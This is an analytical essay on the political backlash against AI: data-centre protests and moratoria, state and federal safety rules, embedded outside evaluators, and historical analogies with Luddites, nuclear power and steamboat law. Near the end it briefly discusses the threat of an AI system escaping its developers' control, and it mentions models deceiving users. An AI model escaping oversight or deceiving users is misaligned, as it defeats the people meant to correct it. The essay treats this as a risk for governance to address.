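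Protests against the AI laboratories themselves have been much smaller. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There have also been attacks. In April 2026 someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt in either case. The British government responded to Luddite violence by sending soldiers and hanging some of those involved, and more attacks on AI's supporters would give officials a reason to treat peaceful opponents as a threat.

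### Five complaints with different remedies

People who oppose AI want quite different things:

| Complaint | Main campaigners | What they have won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Jobs** | Unions, artists, office workers | Limits on AI in some contracts, such as Hollywood writers' in 2023 |
| **Power bills, water and noise** | People who live near data centres | Refusals, moratoria and zoning rules |
| **Harm to children** | Bereaved parents | Parental controls, and a 2025 California law on companion chatbots |
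| **Copyright** | Authors, artists and publishers | Payments, including $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025 |
| **Loss of control over AI** | Researchers and safety groups | Disclosure laws, and some outside access to laboratories |

A company can settle most of these complaints without addressing the others. If a data centre pays for its own power station and recycles its water, its neighbours may drop their objections, but the models it runs will be just as likely to help a hacker or deceive their users. Paying authors may likewise settle their complaint without making the models any safer.

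The complaints can also support each other. The Ten Hours movement combined worry about men's jobs with evidence of injured children, and both led to the same demand for shorter hours. The only demand that opponents of AI share is to build less. That is enough to block a project, but Occupy Wall Street achieved little when its angry coalition couldn't agree on what should come next.

Data centres attract so much of the anger partly because people can vote on them and town councils can refuse them planning permission, a power councils don't have over chatbots. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that the elections gave Americans a tangible way to fight back.

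### Which results reduce a hazard

Public pressure clearly caused the local refusals of data centres, since officials who ignored it lost their jobs. In Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, voters recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a Meta data centre. The refusals protect residents from noise, demands on their water and possibly higher bills, but they do little about the dangers of AI itself, because a company can train a model in one state and offer it in all fifty.

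New York's pause is a mild example of the same problem. The Associated Press's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the state had not been a destination for the biggest data centres. The order could still have a lasting effect because it requires regulators to write standards for energy and water use. A similar bill in Maine failed because the governor did not want to block a project in a town that had lost its mill.

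If enough states adopted moratoria on data centres, they could slow the whole industry. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. A one-year halt in all of them would delay at most that 45 percent by a year, and the delay would probably be shorter, since developers can move to other states or abroad. Extra time reduces the danger from AI only if somebody uses it to make the systems safer, and none of the moratoria require that.

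State safety laws address the models more directly. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law, based on Bores's bill, that December. The protests over data centres had little to do with either law. Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California acted as the kind of political entrepreneur Wilson described, and public unease probably made the laws easier to pass. The laws give officials information that the nuclear regulator lacked before Three Mile Island, but neither requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

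The federal government went further in June 2026, at least formally. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore describes the arrangement as licensing in practice.

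Public pressure is a weak explanation for this order. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and export controls are a tool of national security policy. The order might well reduce a hazard, because examiners could find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model. It is hard to know whether they do, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to a November report in The Information. The process also depends on one president's wishes, so it could end with his presidency.

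The use of outside evaluators is more plausibly a result of public pressure. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with an arrangement for four organisations, including METR, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

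Both companies acted within weeks of an election in which AI was unpopular, and inviting inspectors is easier for a company than having Congress impose them. Still, METR had been testing models from both companies since 2023, so closer access might have come anyway. The evaluators have skilled staff and can see inside the companies, as the factory inspectors could after 1833. Unlike the inspectors, they cannot penalise a company or stop a release, and the companies could presumably end the arrangement. This is a promising start on industry self-regulation, but the American nuclear industry's version was backed by a state regulator and a shared insurer.

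ABC News also reports that company leaders met Trump at the White House in September, and that he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Of these results, the constitution looks most like reassurance. Whether it amounts to more depends on who checks compliance and what happens to a company that breaks its promises.

### The case that the backlash will fail

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* starts with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk who earned his living as a scribe and complained in the 1470s that printers were corrupting girls with cheap copies of Ovid. The article argues that protests like his fail because a new technology has many more winners than losers. Textiles employed as many as a million people in Britain, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. Most people gained cheaper cloth and had little reason to help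 the Luddites. Similarly, legal AI may hurt junior lawyers, but it will make legal services cheaper for everyone else.

This is a reasonable account of why workers seldom stop a machine from being adopted, but it leaves out too much to serve as a general history because its examples are mostly communications media and labour-saving machinery. Germany did close its nuclear plants, and European farmers still grow almost no genetically modified crops. The account also measures failure by whether the technology spread, although Britain gained factory inspectors as its factories spread.

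The polls give some support to the article's argument about winners, because half of Americans already say AI is good for them personally. But the article concedes that AI threatens doctors, lawyers and writers, who are more numerous than the croppers were and have far more political influence. The revolt against data centres also doesn't fit the article's picture of skilled graduates as the loudest critics, since small towns have led much of it.

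### The case that protest can restrain a technology

Harrison's research on AI activism includes estimates for Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops and Germany's nuclear phase-out. These are informed guesses, but they are enough to show that public opposition to a technology can succeed.

The campaigns against modified food and nuclear power are less useful for predicting what will happen to AI. European supermarkets could replace modified soy with ordinary soy at little cost, and Germany could burn coal instead of using nuclear power. A company that stops using AI while its competitors continue may lose business, and the firms that sell AI have a lot of money at stake. AI is more like the motor car of the 1920s, whose makers lost the early argument about child deaths and then paid to shift public attention elsewhere. But opponents of AI have an advantage that pedestrians lacked,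 because the industry needs permission to build thousands of acres of new facilities. Axios quotes Morgan Stanley's warning to investors that public pushback is "emerging as a binding constraint".

### Waiting for an accident

Many people who worry about AI expect a serious accident to change the politics. Three Mile Island suggests this can happen, but only under certain conditions. The accident led to rapid improvements because engineers already knew how to fix the faults it exposed and because the power companies had their own reasons to inspect one another.

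For some AI accidents, a remedy is fairly readily available. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, Congress could make the June framework compulsory and give public inspectors the same kind of access as METR. The companies might accept this, because a disaster at one laboratory would damage all of them. It would be harder to respond to an accident in which a system escaped its developers' control. Researchers can test for some dangerous behaviour, but they have no equivalent of the water-pressure test that shows whether a boiler will hold. A frightened legislature would then be more likely to pass something like the steamboat law of 1838, or to stop AI development altogether.

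### The cost of an overreaction

Critics of nuclear regulation, such as Penney, think that fear deprived the world of cheap, clean power. On this view, opponents of AI could likewise hold back medicine and science. Technology companies also say that blocking data centres costs local jobs and helps China.

The warning deserves some weight, because delaying a treatment that works harms people, even if nobody can name them, just as the coal smoke did. But protest was only one cause of American nuclear power's decline, so the decline is a poor measure of the harm protest alone can do. Nothing so drastic has happened to AI, either. New York's pause lasts at most a year, while American utilities ordered no reactors for three decades.

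The nuclear comparison is more useful for choosing between restrictions. A ban on all large data centres equally delays AI that would help a cancer researcher and AI that would help a hacker. Testing the most capable models before release delays the researcher much less and targets the danger. If governments adopt only broad bans, they could repeat Germany's mistake with nuclear power, giving up benefits without removing the greater hazard.

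### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology more than with most other precedents. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, on subjects from arms control to power station safety. She found that they repeatedly list the same differences: AI is software, which is harder to detect and control than uranium; it changes faster; private companies dominate it; and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

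Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful, partly because researchers can learn from policies that would not transfer to AI. For example, many authors want an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear material. Critics explained why inspectors could not track software, which led researchers to study computer chips instead, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. Data centre protesters are therefore targeting the part of the industry that scholars consider easiest to govern, though their aim is to protect water and electricity. However, control over chips can't bring back a trained model once a company has released it for anyone to download, a limit with no close nuclear parallel.

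The slow pace of past reforms is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to repeat their success. Congress took fourteen years to replace its weak steamboat law, and Britain didn't have paid factory inspectors until 31 years after its first factory law. AI companies now release new models several times a year. A law that specifies particular tests could be out of date before officials have hired anyone to run them, so legislators would do better to create a body that can change its own rules, as the supervising steamboat inspectors could.

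AI is also a general-purpose technology. A nuclear reactor makes electricity in one place under one licence, while a single AI model may write software, advise patients and run a toy. No single agency knows all those uses, and people who rely on some of them will resist a phase-out. Several authors in Hatz's review nevertheless want one outside body with a clear mandate. That seems sensible for testing the most powerful models, while medical regulators could keep judging medical products.

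The review treats international rivalry mainly as something the two technologies share, but rivalry also sets the AI case apart from most of the popular backlashes. Nobody argued in 1966 that safer cars would let the Soviet Union win, and Germany's neighbours gained no military advantage when it closed its reactors. Governments that see AI as a source of power have a stronger motive to override protest, as the Atomic Energy Commission's early haste suggests.

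Rivalry can also make safety measures backfire. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety research can increase the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This resembles Peltzman's argument about drivers in safer cars, and it depends just as much on how strongly people respond. In the model, races between closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous. A halt that slowed only the leading country could let its rivals catch up, so opponents who care about loss of control need agreements between countries as well as domestic votes like those in Ohio.

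The last difference is that AI may give less warning before its worst failure. Boilers burst hundreds of times before Congress got the law right, and each explosion left most of the country unharmed. Three Mile Island frightened a whole industry without killing anyone. If AI's worst failure were a system that people could not regain control of, the first clear demonstration might come too late to act on. Smaller failures may well come first, since AI systems are widely used and already make mistakes, but somebody has to recognise them as warnings. The 1977 malfunction at Davis-Besse was such a warning, and nobody passed on the lesson in time. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, proposes that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, so that they cannot later dismiss an embarrassing incident as minor.
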